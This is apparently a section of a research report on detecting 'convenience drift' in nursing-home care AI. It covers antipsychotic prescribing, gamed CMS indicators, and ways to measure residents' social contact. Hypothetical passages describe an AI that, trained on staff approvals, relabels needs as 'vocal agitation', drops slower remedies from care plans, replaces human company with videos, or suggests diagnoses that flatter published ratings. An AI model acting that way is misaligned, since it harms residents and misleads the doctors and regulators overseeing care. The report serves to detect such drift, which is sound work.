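Antipsychotics help a little at best. *Impact of the Covid‐19 pandemic on neuropsychiatric symptoms and antipsychotic prescribing* (McDermid, Ballard and colleagues, 2023) reports that trials found a borderline benefit against aggression for risperidone, but none for agitation or psychosis. The harm is better established. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 17 trials with 5,106 patients, averaging 8 to 12 weeks. About 4.5% of patients on an antipsychotic died, compared with 2.6% on a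 placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 50 people treated. Since 2008, all antipsychotics have carried the FDA's strongest warning about their use in elderly people with dementia.

Some prescriptions are still warranted, so an evaluator can't count every one as a harm. The American Psychiatric Association accepts antipsychotics in dementia when symptoms are severe, dangerous or very distressing to the patient, provided that staff have tried other approaches first and the doctor keeps the dose low and the treatment short.

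HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026) describes prescriptions well outside those limits. It draws on 40 CMS inspections conducted between 2018 and 2021. One home medicated a woman for shouting at night, which her family said she did when staff were slow to answer her call light. Another medicated a 102-year-old who resisted having her brief changed, although a nurse had found that explaining what was happening calmed her. A director of nursing told inspectors that medication was "fastest and easiest". HHS OIG chose these inspections partly because they had found misuse, so they can't show how common misuse is.

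### How an AI could raise prescribing without recommending a drug

Brown University School of Public Health's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (2024) explains that nursing staff are usually the first to say that a resident's behaviour needs managing, and the doctor or nurse practitioner then decides what to prescribe. An AI that drafts notes or scores behaviour would be involved in that first step.

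One of HHS OIG's cases involved no AI but shows how much a report can affect treatment. A psychologist noted that a man with dementia seemed a little more agitated, and his doctor raised the dose of his antipsychotic. Staff then discovered that he had pneumonia. He came back from hospital much better, even singing, but nobody reconsidered the higher dose.

Ruth's carers might dictate their notes to the AI. One says that Ruth called out until someone took her to the toilet. The AI could write that, or it could write "vocal agitation, late afternoon" and add a point to her behaviour score. The second version is shorter and gives the carers no further work, so training on their approvals could favour it. A doctor who reads three weeks of "vocal agitation" may then prescribe a psychotropic drug, and a search of the AI's output would find no advice about drugs.

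An AI could have the same effect by leaving things out of a care plan. Another resident described by HHS OIG hated the shower nozzle but stayed much calmer when staff poured water from a cup. The home gave her antipsychotics, and her care plan didn't mention the cup. An AI that drafts care plans could learn to omit slower remedies like this one if carers kept deleting them.

Staff can give some drugs without a new decision by the doctor. At a home in Louisiana, a doctor had allowed an 88-year-old a second antipsychotic dose at bedtime if he needed it. Nurses gave it nearly every night without assessing him, and one said they wanted to "keep it smooth sailing".

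McDermid and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much the label could matter. They studied 666 people with dementia in UK homes and interviewed care staff to score each resident's symptoms. Of the residents with clinically significant agitation, 54.8% were on an antipsychotic, compared with 15.8% of those with neither agitation nor psychosis. If an AI's wording moved ten residents in every hundred from the second group to the first, and doctors treated them like the rest of that group, about four more would end up on the drug:

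10 × (0.548 − 0.158) = 3.9

The true effect would probably be smaller, because doctors also examine residents and many residents described as agitated really are. An AI could also reduce prescribing, for example by prompting staff to check for pain or infection before they call the doctor.

### Prescribing during the pandemic

Prescribing can change considerably when homes are under strain, as it did during Covid-19. McDermid and colleagues compared the residents they assessed in 2021 and January 2022 with 1,006 people in an earlier study of 69 UK homes. They found that 32% were on antipsychotics, up from 18% in the earlier study, while symptoms were about as common as before.

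Homes varied widely around this average. The median rate was 7% in the third of homes that prescribed least, 20% in the middle third and 59% in the top third. Before the pandemic, only two homes had been above 33%. Residents of the high-prescribing homes were slightly more agitated, but not enough to explain the gap. These homes also did not have significantly more sick leave or agency staff.

The two studies covered different homes, so the comparison can't show that any particular home changed. McDermid and colleagues suggest that doctors' visits may be part of the explanation, since most reviews of residents took place by video or phone. A doctor who can't see Ruth has to rely on what someone writes about her, and an AI's choice of words would have the most influence in that situation.

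### Twenty years of watched indicators

The US has run something close to an experiment on how nursing homes respond when they know their antipsychotic use is being measured. In 2012 CMS began a national campaign to reduce antipsychotic use in dementia and started publishing each home's rate. In 2015 it added the rate to the star ratings. The rate was the share of long-stay residents who had received an antipsychotic in the seven days before their MDS assessment. It excluded residents the home reported as having schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease.

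The campaign succeeded on this measure, with reported use falling from 23.9% in 2011 to 14.5% in 2021, according to *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* (Shireman, Roma and colleagues, 2026). The study itself measured how long residents stayed on the drugs, which CMS wasn't publishing. It used pharmacy claims to follow 43,668 new courses of treatment among long-stay residents with dementia. Residents spent an average of 125.9 of the first 180 days on the drug before the campaign and 120.5 afterwards. They had become somewhat more likely to stop within six months, but more than half were still taking the drug at that point.

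Nursing homes themselves reported both the drug use and the exemptions used to calculate the published rate. Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, checked both against Medicare claims for 2018 and 2019. Their data covered 238,778 long-stay residents aged 65 or over in 15,684 homes, with each resident counted once per quarter. To check drug use, they started with pharmacy claims and looked for a matching entry in the MDS. To check diagnoses, they started with the MDS and looked for a hospital's or doctor's bill with the same diagnosis in the previous four quarters.

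Homes reported 87.8% of the antipsychotic use in the claims. Only 54.8% of the schizophrenia diagnoses in the Minimum Data Set (MDS) had support in the claims.

The first figure is less damning than it looks because the MDS covers only seven days, so an honest home will miss a short course that ended earlier in the quarter. The claims were incomplete too, so neither source would be enough alone. Chen and Grabowski counted about 30,000 resident-quarters in which homes reported antipsychotics but for which they found no matching claim, slightly more than the roughly 26,000 with a claim but no report.

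The diagnoses are more troubling, because schizophrenia rarely begins late in life. Residents whose exempting diagnosis appeared only in the MDS accounted for 16.2% of the antipsychotic use that appeared in both sources. If CMS had required claims to support these diagnoses, about a quarter more antipsychotic users would have counted against their homes.

### How a diagnosis can hide a drug

The published rate worked like this:

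rate = residents on an antipsychotic with no exempting diagnosis ÷ all residents with no exempting diagnosis

If 12 of the 60 residents in Ruth's home take an antipsychotic and none is exempt, the rate is 20%. If someone adds a schizophrenia diagnosis to the records of six of the 12, which exempts them, the rate falls to 6 ÷ 54, or 11%, even though all 12 still take the same doses.

Some homes lowered their reported antipsychotic rates by adding schizophrenia diagnoses. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), which draws on the same 40 inspections, describes one home whose rate dropped from more than 80% to 5% within a few years. In some homes, the electronic record system alerted nurses to any resident who had an antipsychotic but no schizophrenia diagnosis, prompting them to add one. These alerts helped corrupt the indicator without needing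 machine learning. An AI that suggests diagnoses or MDS answers could do the same thing less visibly, particularly if its vendor advertised better star ratings.

Researchers disagree about how widespread the practice was. *PUBLIC REPORTING OF NH ANTIPSYCHOTIC USE* (Lucas, Bowblis and colleagues, 2019) used MDS assessments from 2011 to 2015 in a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change over time in homes that had to report their antipsychotic rate with the change in homes that were exempt from reporting. Exempting diagnoses didn't change when publication began, but from 2014 they rose in the homes that had to report, especially among residents aged 65 and over. Tumolo's *Schizophrenia Codes for Nursing Home Patients With Dementia Grew After Antipsychotic Reporting* summarises a separate study of nearly 3 million residents, which also found a rise among people with dementia, and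 a larger one among Black residents than White residents.

Theresa Shireman's group at Brown reached the opposite conclusion. They tested whether the trend in new exempting diagnoses among residents with dementia changed after the 2012 campaign and after the 2015 star-rating change. Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* reports that neither was associated with an increase. For-profit homes had more of these diagnoses than non-profit homes, but the rate was below 4% in both.

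These findings may be compatible. The increase that Lucas and colleagues found began between the two policy dates, so a search for changes at those dates might miss it. Abuse by a small number of homes would also barely affect a national trend. A 2022 HHS OIG report found that unsupported schizophrenia diagnoses were concentrated in 99 homes, and at least a fifth of the residents in each had one. Shireman favours audits that target such outliers, according to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication. An evaluator of care AI should likewise check how much homes differ before trusting an average.

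### When one drug replaces another

Homes can also improve a monitored rate by sedating residents with drugs that the rate doesn't count. In an earlier case, antipsychotic use rose after CMS began publishing homes' use of physical restraints in 2002, according to an analysis of six large states that the trade publication McKnight's reported.

Bowblis, Lucas and Brunt (2015), in *The Effects of Antipsychotic Quality Reporting on Antipsychotic and Psychoactive Medication Use*, looked for a similar shift when the antipsychotic rate became public. They analysed 40,415 inspections from the six quarters before and the six quarters after, again comparing homes that had to report with homes that didn't:

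| Change after publication, in percentage points | Homes that had to report | Exempt homes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotics | −1.94 | −1.40 | −0.54 |
| Hypnotics (sleeping drugs) | −0.60 | −1.21 | +0.61 |

Reporting homes cut antipsychotic use by about half a percentage point more than exempt homes, and cut hypnotic use by about half a percentage point less. The share of residents on any psychoactive drug fell equally in both groups. This pattern is consistent with homes substituting hypnotics for antipsychotics, though the study didn't track whether individual residents switched drugs.

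Crystal and colleagues read the national figures differently, taking the fall in sedative-hypnotic use from 6.3% of residents in 2011 to 3.6% in 2016 as evidence that homes did not replace antipsychotics with these drugs. But their figures have no comparison group, so they can't rule out that sedative-hypnotic use fell everywhere but fell less where homes had a reason to replace antipsychotics.

The more likely replacements were antiepileptics, which are seizure drugs, some of which also sedate or steady mood. In *Prescribing Trends and Associated Outcomes of Antiepileptic Drugs and Other Psychotropic Medications* (2024), Winter, Kerns and colleagues pointed out that antiepileptics were the only class of psychotropic drug that homes did not have to report in the MDS. They cite a study covering 2009 to 2014 in which use of every class declined among long-stay residents except mood-stabilising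 antiepileptics, whose use grew faster after the campaign began. Claims data from Virginia suggest a second increase during the pandemic. Winter and colleagues are now testing this nationally and expect to finish in 2027.

The most recent national figures come from Gerlach, Zhang and colleagues' *Off‐Label Initiation of Gabapentin and Valproic Acid Among Long‐Stay Nursing Home Residents* (July 2026). They counted a long-stay resident as starting one of these two antiepileptics if she filled a prescription in 2021 after six months without one. They searched her records from six months before that prescription to six months after it for a condition the FDA has approved the drug to treat. If they found none, they classed the prescription as potentially off-label.

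Of 40,808 residents who started gabapentin, 85.0% had no condition for which it is approved. The same was true of 64.8% of the 29,585 who started valproic acid, and the share was higher among residents with dementia (67.2%) than among those without (47.4%). Only 31% of the residents with dementia who started valproic acid off-label had any behavioural symptoms in their MDS assessment. A Cochrane review of trials had found that valproic acid does not reduce agitation in dementia and causes sedation.

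Gerlach and colleagues suggest that doctors may be using these drugs to avoid antipsychotics and opioids. Their data are compatible with that but can't establish it. The data cover a single year, so they don't show whether use rose as antipsychotic use fell. About 40% of the people who started valproic acid off-label had taken an antipsychotic in the previous year, but the researchers don't report whether the new drug replaced it or was added to it. The evidence from gabapentin is weaker still. Nearly everyone who started it off-label had a pain diagnosis, so if it replaced anything, it more probably replaced an opioid than a sedative. Off-label use also isn't necessarily wrong.

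The low rate of recorded symptoms could mean that doctors were sedating calm people, but it could also mean that staff didn't write the symptoms down, or that the symptoms occurred outside the seven days the MDS covers. This uncertainty matters less for evaluating an AI than for explaining what happened in 2021, because an AI that increased reports of agitation could increase valproic acid prescriptions while the antipsychotic rate stayed flat.

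### The measure since January 2026

CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) describes how the agency rebuilt the measure. The new version uses the MDS, claims, and encounter data, the equivalent of claims from the private plans that cover many Medicare members. It counts a resident if a pharmacy filled an antipsychotic prescription for her at any time in the quarter while she lived in the home. A diagnosis in the MDS now exempts a resident only if claims or encounter data support it.

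CMS calculated that the national rate would rise from 14.64% under the old measure to 16.98% under the new one. The difference allows a rough check on the campaign's success, a 9.4-point fall in the reported rate between 2011 and 2021. Even if the whole 2.3-point difference were due to misreporting that began after 2011, about three-quarters of the fall would remain, so most of it was probably real.

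The new measure needed several repairs in its first year:

- CMS had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia. It planned to correct this in April 2026 and to adjust the star-rating thresholds too, according to WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*, a notice from a state association of care providers.
- Incomplete data led CMS to include hospice residents, who should have been exempt. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* puts them at about 2% of residents in the measure for the first quarter of 2026. CMS scheduled that correction for October.
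- The lists of drug codes that CMS had published with the measure were out of date, and it replaced them in March in an erratum to CMS's *Minimum Data Set (MDS) 3.0 Quality Measures User’s Manual*. The calculations themselves had used the right codes.

None of these errors was large nationally, but any of them could mislead someone watching a single home. If Ruth's home had installed a care AI in January 2026 and compared its published rate before and after, it might have blamed the AI for a rise that came entirely from the new definition. Homes can avoid this mistake by using CMS's reports to them, which include the new measure from the second quarter of 2024 onward. A manual that takes effect in January 2027 updates the drug codes again but does not change the measure's specification, according to Skilled Nursing News' *‘Little Opportunity to Prepare’* (2026). The manual also retires the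 physical restraint measure, because homes now use restraints so little that their rates hardly differ. An evaluator who worries that an AI might encourage restraints in place of drugs will have to track restraints separately.

The drug half of the measure is now much harder for a home to influence, but the diagnosis half is only somewhat harder. In Provider, a trade magazine for care homes, Jessie McGill of a nurses' association advises homes to work with doctors so that diagnoses such as schizophrenia come up during visits and go on the bill. That is sensible for a resident who really has schizophrenia, but HHS OIG's inspections found a medical director who had diagnosed a 77-year-old with it without seeing or evaluating the resident. A bill from such a doctor would appear to support the diagnosis.

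### Does counting antipsychotics deter warranted treatment?

Clinicians and providers object that the measure treats good and bad prescribing alike. The American Society of Consultant Pharmacists wants a measure that accounts for the documented reasons for a drug and how well it works. It issued its statement (ASCP 2026) the day after HHS OIG's two reports came out. Bipolar disorder is an approved use of antipsychotics, yet residents who have it still count against the home. Chen and Grabowski cite evidence that antipsychotic use also fell among residents with exempting conditions, who may have needed the drugs and whom the measure didn't include.

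In McGill's example, a hospital gives a resident with dementia an antipsychotic during a two-day stay and puts it on her discharge orders. If the pharmacy fills the order before the home can cancel it, she counts as receiving an antipsychotic that quarter, even if she never takes a tablet at the home.

The best reply comes from Crystal and colleagues' data on who stopped getting the drugs. Between 2011 and 2016, antipsychotic use fell by 29% among all long-stay residents studied, but by 21% among those with recorded physical aggression and by only 9% among those with bipolar disorder. Doctors seem to have cut back most where the case for the drug was weakest. Exempting bipolar disorder, however, could become another way to hide drug use, because earlier research that Crystal and colleagues cite found that this diagnosis is often vague in nursing homes and often comes after one of dementia.

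Still, averages can't show that nobody went without a drug she needed. Even if most of the cuts were sensible, that doesn't help a resident who is terrified by hallucinations every night. The objection is strongest against a measure that lowers a home's star rating for each additional resident on a drug. It is weaker against a tripwire, meaning an indicator with a threshold set in advance, if crossing the threshold leads someone to review the residents and the AI. The home then has no reason to refuse a warranted prescription.

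### A better tripwire from pharmacy records

An evaluator looking for convenience drift needs to know whether sedation has increased since the AI arrived or changed. She can find out by comparing each home with its own past, without deciding which prescriptions are appropriate. She can therefore drop the exemptions and count residents with schizophrenia both before and after, so nobody can lower the figure by adding a diagnosis.

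She should also count all sedating drugs together, including antiepileptics, hypnotics and drugs for anxiety. Gabapentin and opioids sedate people but mostly treat pain, so they are better counted separately, where a sudden rise would still be visible.

Shireman and colleagues' method shows how to turn pharmacy fills into courses of treatment. Each fill comes with a date and a number of days' supply, so the researchers could work out on which days a resident had the drug in hand. A new start was a fill after at least 90 days without any antipsychotic, and a stop was a gap of 30 days or more. The same rules would work for other sedating drugs:

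| Measure | How to calculate it | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Any sedating drug | Share of residents with a supply in hand on a given day | A real rise in sedation that a switch between drugs would hide |
| New starts | Residents who fill a sedating drug after 90 days without one | More reports of agitation leading to prescriptions |
| Dose | Daily amount dispensed ÷ a standard dose for that drug, added up for each resident | Higher doses, or "as needed" doses that have become routine |
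| Duration | Days from the first fill to a gap of at least 30 days | Drugs that continue after the reason for them has gone |

New starts should give the earliest warning. In a chain of 50 homes where 600 residents take a sedating drug, each for a year on average, about 50 residents would start one each month and about 50 would stop. If an AI's reports doubled the number of starts, the evaluator would see 100 starts in the first month instead of 50, while the total number of residents taking a sedating drug would rise by only about 8%, from 600 to 650. The monthly count would be of little use in a single home that averages one start a month, because two would often happen by chance.

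Pharmacy records could also reveal illness that staff had mistaken for agitation. In one of HHS OIG's cases, a home started a woman on an antipsychotic while she had a urinary tract infection, which can cause delirium. Pharmacy records also list antibiotics, so an evaluator could count how often a sedating drug is started, or its dose raised, within two weeks of an antibiotic. Nobody seems to have tested this indicator, and some matches would be coincidental, but it would take very little work to calculate.

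A filled prescription doesn't prove that the resident took the drug, and one insurer's claims omit drugs that another paid for. Claims also take months to arrive, although a chain could ask its pharmacies for dispensing records. As HHS OIG noted in 2022, Medicare's drug claims don't include a diagnosis, so they don't show why a doctor prescribed a drug.

Prescribing figures also cannot show whether the AI contributed to the sedation. To find out, the evaluator would have to check the reports that reached the doctor. An outside nurse, without knowing the AI's scores, could spend an afternoon with a sample of the residents it had scored as agitated and write down what she saw. If the AI had recorded "vocal agitation" and the nurse had recorded that the resident asked for the toilet four times, the home could correct the AI's notes before a doctor acted on them.

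## How can residents' social contact be measured, and what would a fall in it mean?

Suppose Ruth's carers wash, dress and feed her every day, but nobody sits down to talk to her. Her skin stays intact, her weight is stable and her blood tests are normal. Company is the easiest part of her care to cut, because a nurse who examines her a week later will find no sign that she went without it.

Song, Hoben and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Work Environment With Missed and Rushed Care Tasks*, asked 4,016 care aides in western Canada what they had left undone on their last shift for lack of time. The aides said they had missed talking with residents (32.7%) more often than feeding (6.2%) or dressing them (5.3%). Almost half said they had rushed their conversations. Aides may admit to a missed chat more readily than to a missed meal, so the true gap between social and physical care could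 be smaller.

For *Prioritization decision-making of care in nursing homes* (2024), Hackman, Häggman-Laitila and Hult interviewed 23 Finnish nurses about how they choose what to skip. Some put visible tasks first because colleagues would notice if they didn't, and saw to residents who might complain before those who wouldn't. One nurse described unspoken agreements to drop social care and leave residents in bed on short-staffed days, and said the manager didn't know. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, so the interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a home's manager may be a poor source on how much company residents get.

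A care AI could learn the same priorities. When Ruth calls out one afternoon, it might suggest a singalong video. A carer starts the video, Ruth goes quiet, and the carer accepts the suggestion again the next day. Ruth may enjoy the singing, but her calls no longer bring someone to her door. Staff ratings would rise while she spent less time with other people.

### Watching at fixed intervals

The simplest independent way to measure social contact is to have an outside observer check on residents at set times. Gebhard, Lang and colleagues (2024) did this with 106 people in 12 German homes in *Social interaction of people living with dementia in residential long-term care*. Every 20 minutes between 7:00 and 19:00, apart from breaks, an observer watched each resident for one minute and noted where they were, what they were doing, and whether they were communicating with anyone, in words or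 otherwise.

Residents had no interaction in 71.9% of the 6,134 observations, with a range of 60.2% to 81.3% across homes. Of the interactions, 43.4% were with staff, 40.9% with other residents, and 3.9% with family or friends. Over a twelve-hour day, that comes to nearly an hour and a half with staff and about eight minutes with family or friends. The true times are probably shorter, because a whole minute counted as interaction even if it contained only a single greeting.

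Of the factors the researchers tested, only the resident's location predicted whether an interaction took place. Residents were interacting in 33.4% of observations in communal areas and 16.0% of those in bedrooms and bathrooms. If location itself causes the difference, an AI that moves two and a half hours of Ruth's morning from the dining room to her bedroom would cost her about 26 minutes of contact:

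150 minutes × (0.334 − 0.160) = 26 minutes

An observer can also scan a whole room at once. Morgan-Brown and Brangan (2016), in *Capturing Interactive Occupation and Social Engagement*, did this every five minutes in the sitting room of a secure Irish unit for older people with dementia and other mental health problems. Residents were unengaged 83% of the time. Staff were busy for 99% of their time in the room, but spent 43% of it on tasks that did not directly engage residents, such as writing notes and laying tables. A second observer scored one session separately and agreed with the first on 91.8% of what they saw.

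Scanning a sitting room is quick, but it misses anyone who isn't there. *The OPERA trial*, a study of exercise in care homes, limited its 15-minute sweeps to public areas in the same way. If an AI kept the quietest residents in their bedrooms, these sweeps would not count them, and the sitting room might even look livelier. To detect this, observers need a list of residents and must find each one.

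Unlike pressure ulcers, social contact can be observed often enough in one home to be useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in interaction from 28% to 21% of observations, an evaluator would need about 590 observations before the change and 590 after. Gebhard and colleagues collected that many from every ten residents in two days. However, the calculation treats each observation as independent, and a visit from Ruth's son could affect all of her observations that afternoon, so watching thirty or forty residents would be safer.

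### Time studies

Thorsell, Nordström and colleagues (2010) measured minutes of care directly in *Time in Care for Older People Living in Nursing Homes*. They gave barcode scanners to the care staff of two Swedish homes with 159 residents in total. For two separate weeks, staff scanned a code whenever they did one of 32 activities. Between 6:45 and 21:15, residents received an average of 75 minutes of face-to-face care a day in one home and 101 minutes in the other. About an hour of this went to each person's most basic needs, and help with meals took nine minutes.

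These minutes depend on staff scanning the right code at the right time, and it would be hard to detect a carer who scanned "conversation" while folding towels. The method therefore isn't independent enough to detect drift toward staff convenience.

For *Social interactions and quality of life of residents in aged care facilities* (Siette, Dodds and colleagues, 2022), observers shadowed 39 residents without dementia in six Australian homes for eight hours each, on weekdays between 9:30 and 17:30. Residents spent 47.9% of the time alone, 34.7% with other residents, 8.0% with staff and 5.2% with family. They spent 38 minutes with staff, in spells averaging 84 seconds. The observations missed much of the washing and dressing at either end of the day, so this is not the total time residents spent with staff.

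Shadowing gives the fullest picture, but it takes a paid observer eight hours to cover one resident for one day. Wearable sensors could track every resident for months.

### How proximity badges work

Vanhems, Barrat and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating Potential Infection Transmission Routes in Hospital Wards Using Wearable Proximity Sensors*, describe a system they used on a geriatric ward in Lyon. Their aim was to study infection, but the same data show who spends time with whom. The system works like this:

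1. Each person wears a badge on the chest that sends out very weak radio packets. The signal is so weak that another badge can pick it up only within about 1 to 1.5 metres.
2. The human body blocks radio waves at the frequency the badges use. Two badges can therefore exchange packets only when their wearers face each other, with neither body in the way.
3. Software divides the day into 20-second intervals. It counts a contact in every interval in which the two badges exchange at least one packet, which is more than 99% likely if the wearers are close and face to face.
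4. The contact ends when a full interval passes without a packet.

The total is then simple to calculate:

minutes of contact = intervals with at least one packet × 20 ÷ 60

Suppose a carer faces Ruth for six intervals, turns away for one to fetch a towel, and faces her again for five. The system records two contacts totalling 11 intervals, or 3 minutes 40 seconds. If the carer hadn't turned away, the system would have recorded one contact of 4 minutes. Turning away doubles the number of contacts but reduces the total time by only 20 seconds, so minutes are the better measure.

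Adding up the minutes for each pair of people can also mislead. If two carers wash Ruth together for ten minutes, the total is 20 minutes with staff, but Ruth had company for only ten. An evaluator should instead count the minutes when at least one person was with her.

The badges also miss some real social contact when people aren't facing each other. A carer who chats to Ruth while pushing her wheelchair is behind her, and two friends sitting side by side on a sofa may face each other only briefly.

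On the Lyon ward, 39% of all contact time was among nurses and nurses' aides, 21% was between these staff and patients, and less than 1% was between patients. Six of these staff accounted for 42% of staff contacts with patients. In a similar care home, measured contact could drop sharply because one sociable carer was on holiday.

### A hospital example from 2026

Contact can sometimes be measured without patients wearing a device. In *Electronic measurement of frequency and duration of close nurse–patient contacts*, Neuwirth, Neuwirth and colleagues (2026) fixed Bluetooth transmitters to the heads of beds in a German hospital and put receivers in nurses' breast pockets. The system estimated distance from signal strength and recorded a contact when a nurse came within 1.5 metres of the patient's head. Nurses in intensive care spent 31.8 minutes of each eight-hour shift that close to patients,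 compared with 9.6 minutes in a unit for less severely ill patients.

The published averages don't agree well with each other. Intensive care nurses had 80.3 contacts per shift, averaging 46.8 seconds each, which gives 63 minutes, about twice the reported total. The other unit's figures have a similar gap. Averages need not multiply exactly to the total, but an evaluator should ask for the raw records before trusting such totals. The comparison between the units is more reliable, since the intensive care total is roughly three times the other unit's on either calculation.

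These minutes are also counted per nurse, across all her patients, so an evaluator would have to add them up by bed to learn how much company one person had. In a care home, a bed sensor could hide drift. If an AI kept Ruth in bed until 10:30, more of her contact with carers would happen there, so the recorded minutes could rise even as she lost the company at breakfast.

### Badges in care homes

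*Prospective cohort study to investigate the burden and transmission of acute gastroenteritis* (Inns, Pulawska-Czub and colleagues, 2017) is a protocol for a study of stomach infections, written before any data came in. Under the protocol, residents, staff and visitors in four care homes in north-west England would wear similar sensors, or keep them close by, for four 24-hour periods. The researchers would then add up how long each pair spent together.

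Thompson, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Quality in care homes*, recorded 204,087 interactions over two months in four homes in Yorkshire. Of the 4,893 that lasted more than two minutes, 2,300 were between staff, 2,033 were between staff and residents, and 493 were between residents. Staff suggested that contacts between staff were the most common because they often work in pairs when caring for residents. That can't be the whole explanation, because two carers with one resident produce two staff–resident contacts for every contact between staff. The study also had almost twice as many staff as residents, which would by itself produce more contacts between staff.

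The durations should be treated with caution because the paper's medians of 8 to 13 minutes for the four homes are hard to reconcile with only about 2% of interactions lasting more than two minutes.

Champredon, Najafi and colleagues (2018), in *Individual movements and contact patterns in a Canadian long-term care facility*, found that contacts between residents lasted 8 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 minutes between residents and staff. *Measuring dynamic social contacts in a rehabilitation hospital*, a four-month study of a 200-bed long-term care facility, also found that the longest contacts were between patients. An evaluator who put badges only on staff would therefore miss some of residents' longest contacts.

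### Missing badges

Only 19 of the 52 residents in the Canadian facility took part. Many of the others had cognitive impairments or physical disabilities and would have needed constant monitoring while wearing a badge. The Yorkshire project did better at including people with dementia, who made up 38% of the residents who started. But *CONTACT* (Thompson, Willis and colleagues, 2024) reports that some residents found the devices distressing or confusing, and that only about 29% of devices worked as expected. The homes also had too few staff to hand out badges to visitors, so the researchers dropped that part of the plan.

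Gaps like these can look like a loss of contact, much as incomplete records can hide a rise in pressure ulcers. Suppose the share of staff wearing a working badge falls from 80% to 60% as enthusiasm fades, and carers spend the same amount of time with residents whether or not they wear one. Recorded contact with staff then falls by a quarter, even though residents have as much company as before. An evaluator can correct for this by counting the working badges on every shift, provided she can tell which ones work.

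The Yorkshire researchers treated a badge as working only if it recorded contact during the day and never showed one unbroken contact of more than six hours. This is a sensible way to detect a badge left in a drawer, but it could also remove the loneliest residents from the data, because a resident whom nobody visits all day produces the same record. Checking daily that each resident is wearing their badge would prevent this.

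For people who can't tolerate a badge, the sensor can go on something they stay close to. *Assessing respiratory epidemic potential in French hospitals* describes hanging sensors on the beds of patients confined to their rooms. A sensor on Ruth's wheelchair might serve the same purpose, provided the evaluator also records when she is out of it.

Staff may change their behaviour when they know they are being measured. In Yorkshire, some felt threatened because managers could see how long they spent with residents or in the smoking shelter. One home had almost complete compliance, while another was ambivalent at best. Carers who worry about their figures might spend more time with residents for a while, or leave the badge in a locker. Neuwirth and colleagues argue that people mostly stop adjusting their behaviour after the first few days. If so, an evaluator should start measuring several weeks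 before the AI arrives and discard the first week. Otherwise the baseline will include any extra time carers spent with residents because they were being measured, and contact will seem to fall when they return to their usual routine.

### Does more contact make residents better off?

Gebhard and colleagues cite studies in which people with dementia who had more social interaction also had better moods, fewer behavioural symptoms and a higher quality of life. These are associations, and the causation could run in either direction. On the Irish unit, for example, one woman's good spirits brought her more contact, because staff particularly liked to banter with her when she always answered with an animated face and a hearty voice.

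Siette and colleagues give the clearest effect sizes, with quality of life correlating at 0.39 with time spent with other residents and at −0.45 with time spent with staff. The negative correlation is more likely to come from the questionnaire than from any harm done by carers. The questionnaire asks about mobility, washing, dressing and pain, so people who need more help from staff score lower almost by definition. The same problem may inflate the positive correlation, because residents who can walk to the lounge will meet more people there.

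Studies that change residents' activities provide better evidence. Cohen-Mansfield (*The impact of group activities and their content on persons with dementia*, 2018) observed 102 people and found that they were more engaged and in a better mood during group activities than at other times. But a group activity offers music or games as well as company, and the study doesn't show which of these helped.

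*Effects of a Digital, Person-Centered, Photo-Activity Intervention on the Social Interaction* compared a digital photo activity with a control activity in a randomised trial. Residents in the photo group were in a better mood, and the activity accounted for about 7% of the variation in mood that other factors in the analysis left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.07). Mood was the only one of seven social interaction subscales on which the groups differed significantly, so the difference could be due to chance.

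An evaluator can't use any of this to calculate how much agitation or illness a lost half-hour of company will cause, but she may not need to. Gebhard and colleagues cite research that found company and meaningful daytime activities to be the two needs that care homes most often fail to meet. Ruth loses something when a home leaves her alone all afternoon, even if her health never suffers.

### Which contact has fallen?

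Badges show that two people were close together, but not whether they spoke or whether either was kind. A carer who changes a resident's sheets in silence can produce the same badge data as one who asks about her grandchildren. Thompson and colleagues cite a study by Edwards and colleagues, who made 1,708 observations of contact with 20 residents. The most common behaviour, in 63% of observations, was not responding to the resident. Supportive engagement occurred in 12%.

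A fall in total contact is therefore hard to interpret until an evaluator separates the different kinds:

| Kind of contact | How to identify it | What a fall could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tasks, such as washing | Observers; badge contacts in bathrooms as a rough guide | Less physical care, or residents doing more for themselves |
| Conversation with staff | Observers close enough to hear | Staff have less time to talk, or the AI gives them fewer reasons to stop by |
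| Other residents | Badges on residents; observers | Residents spend longer in their rooms, because of the AI's advice, illness or an outbreak |
| Visitors | Visitors' badges or the signing-in book | Changes in the family or in visiting rules |
| Machines | Device logs | The device is broken, or people are spending time with the resident instead |

Tasks and conversation can overlap. In the German homes, residents were interacting with staff in about half of the observations of washing, dressing and similar care. If carers kept washing Ruth but stopped talking to her during it, a badge would show no change. Outside observers should therefore sit in on a sample of contacts every few months, with the residents' agreement, and note how many include conversation.

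Time with a chatbot or robot should be counted separately from time with people. Suppose Ruth has 90 minutes of human contact a day before her care home introduces a companion robot, and afterwards has 60 minutes with people and 60 with the robot. Her combined total would rise from 90 to 120 minutes, even though her time with people had fallen by a third. The robot's log would also come from its vendor, which has an interest in showing that residents use the product.

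Time with machines may still benefit residents, even though it is counted separately. Gebhard and colleagues cite evidence that companion robots, some shaped like cats or seals, can increase social interaction among people with dementia, partly because they give a group of residents something to talk about. Those conversations should be counted as contact with other residents. Human contact should therefore rise after a robot arrives if it works this way, and stay level or fall if it mainly keeps people quiet.

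An average can also hide a resident who has almost no social contact. In one Yorkshire home, residents scored an average of 2,665 on a measure that combined how many people they met with how strong those ties were. The resident at the fifth percentile scored 90. That resident could lose all contact without noticeably changing the home's average, so an evaluator should also track the residents with the least contact.

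## How can sites be compared to tell the AI's effect from other causes?

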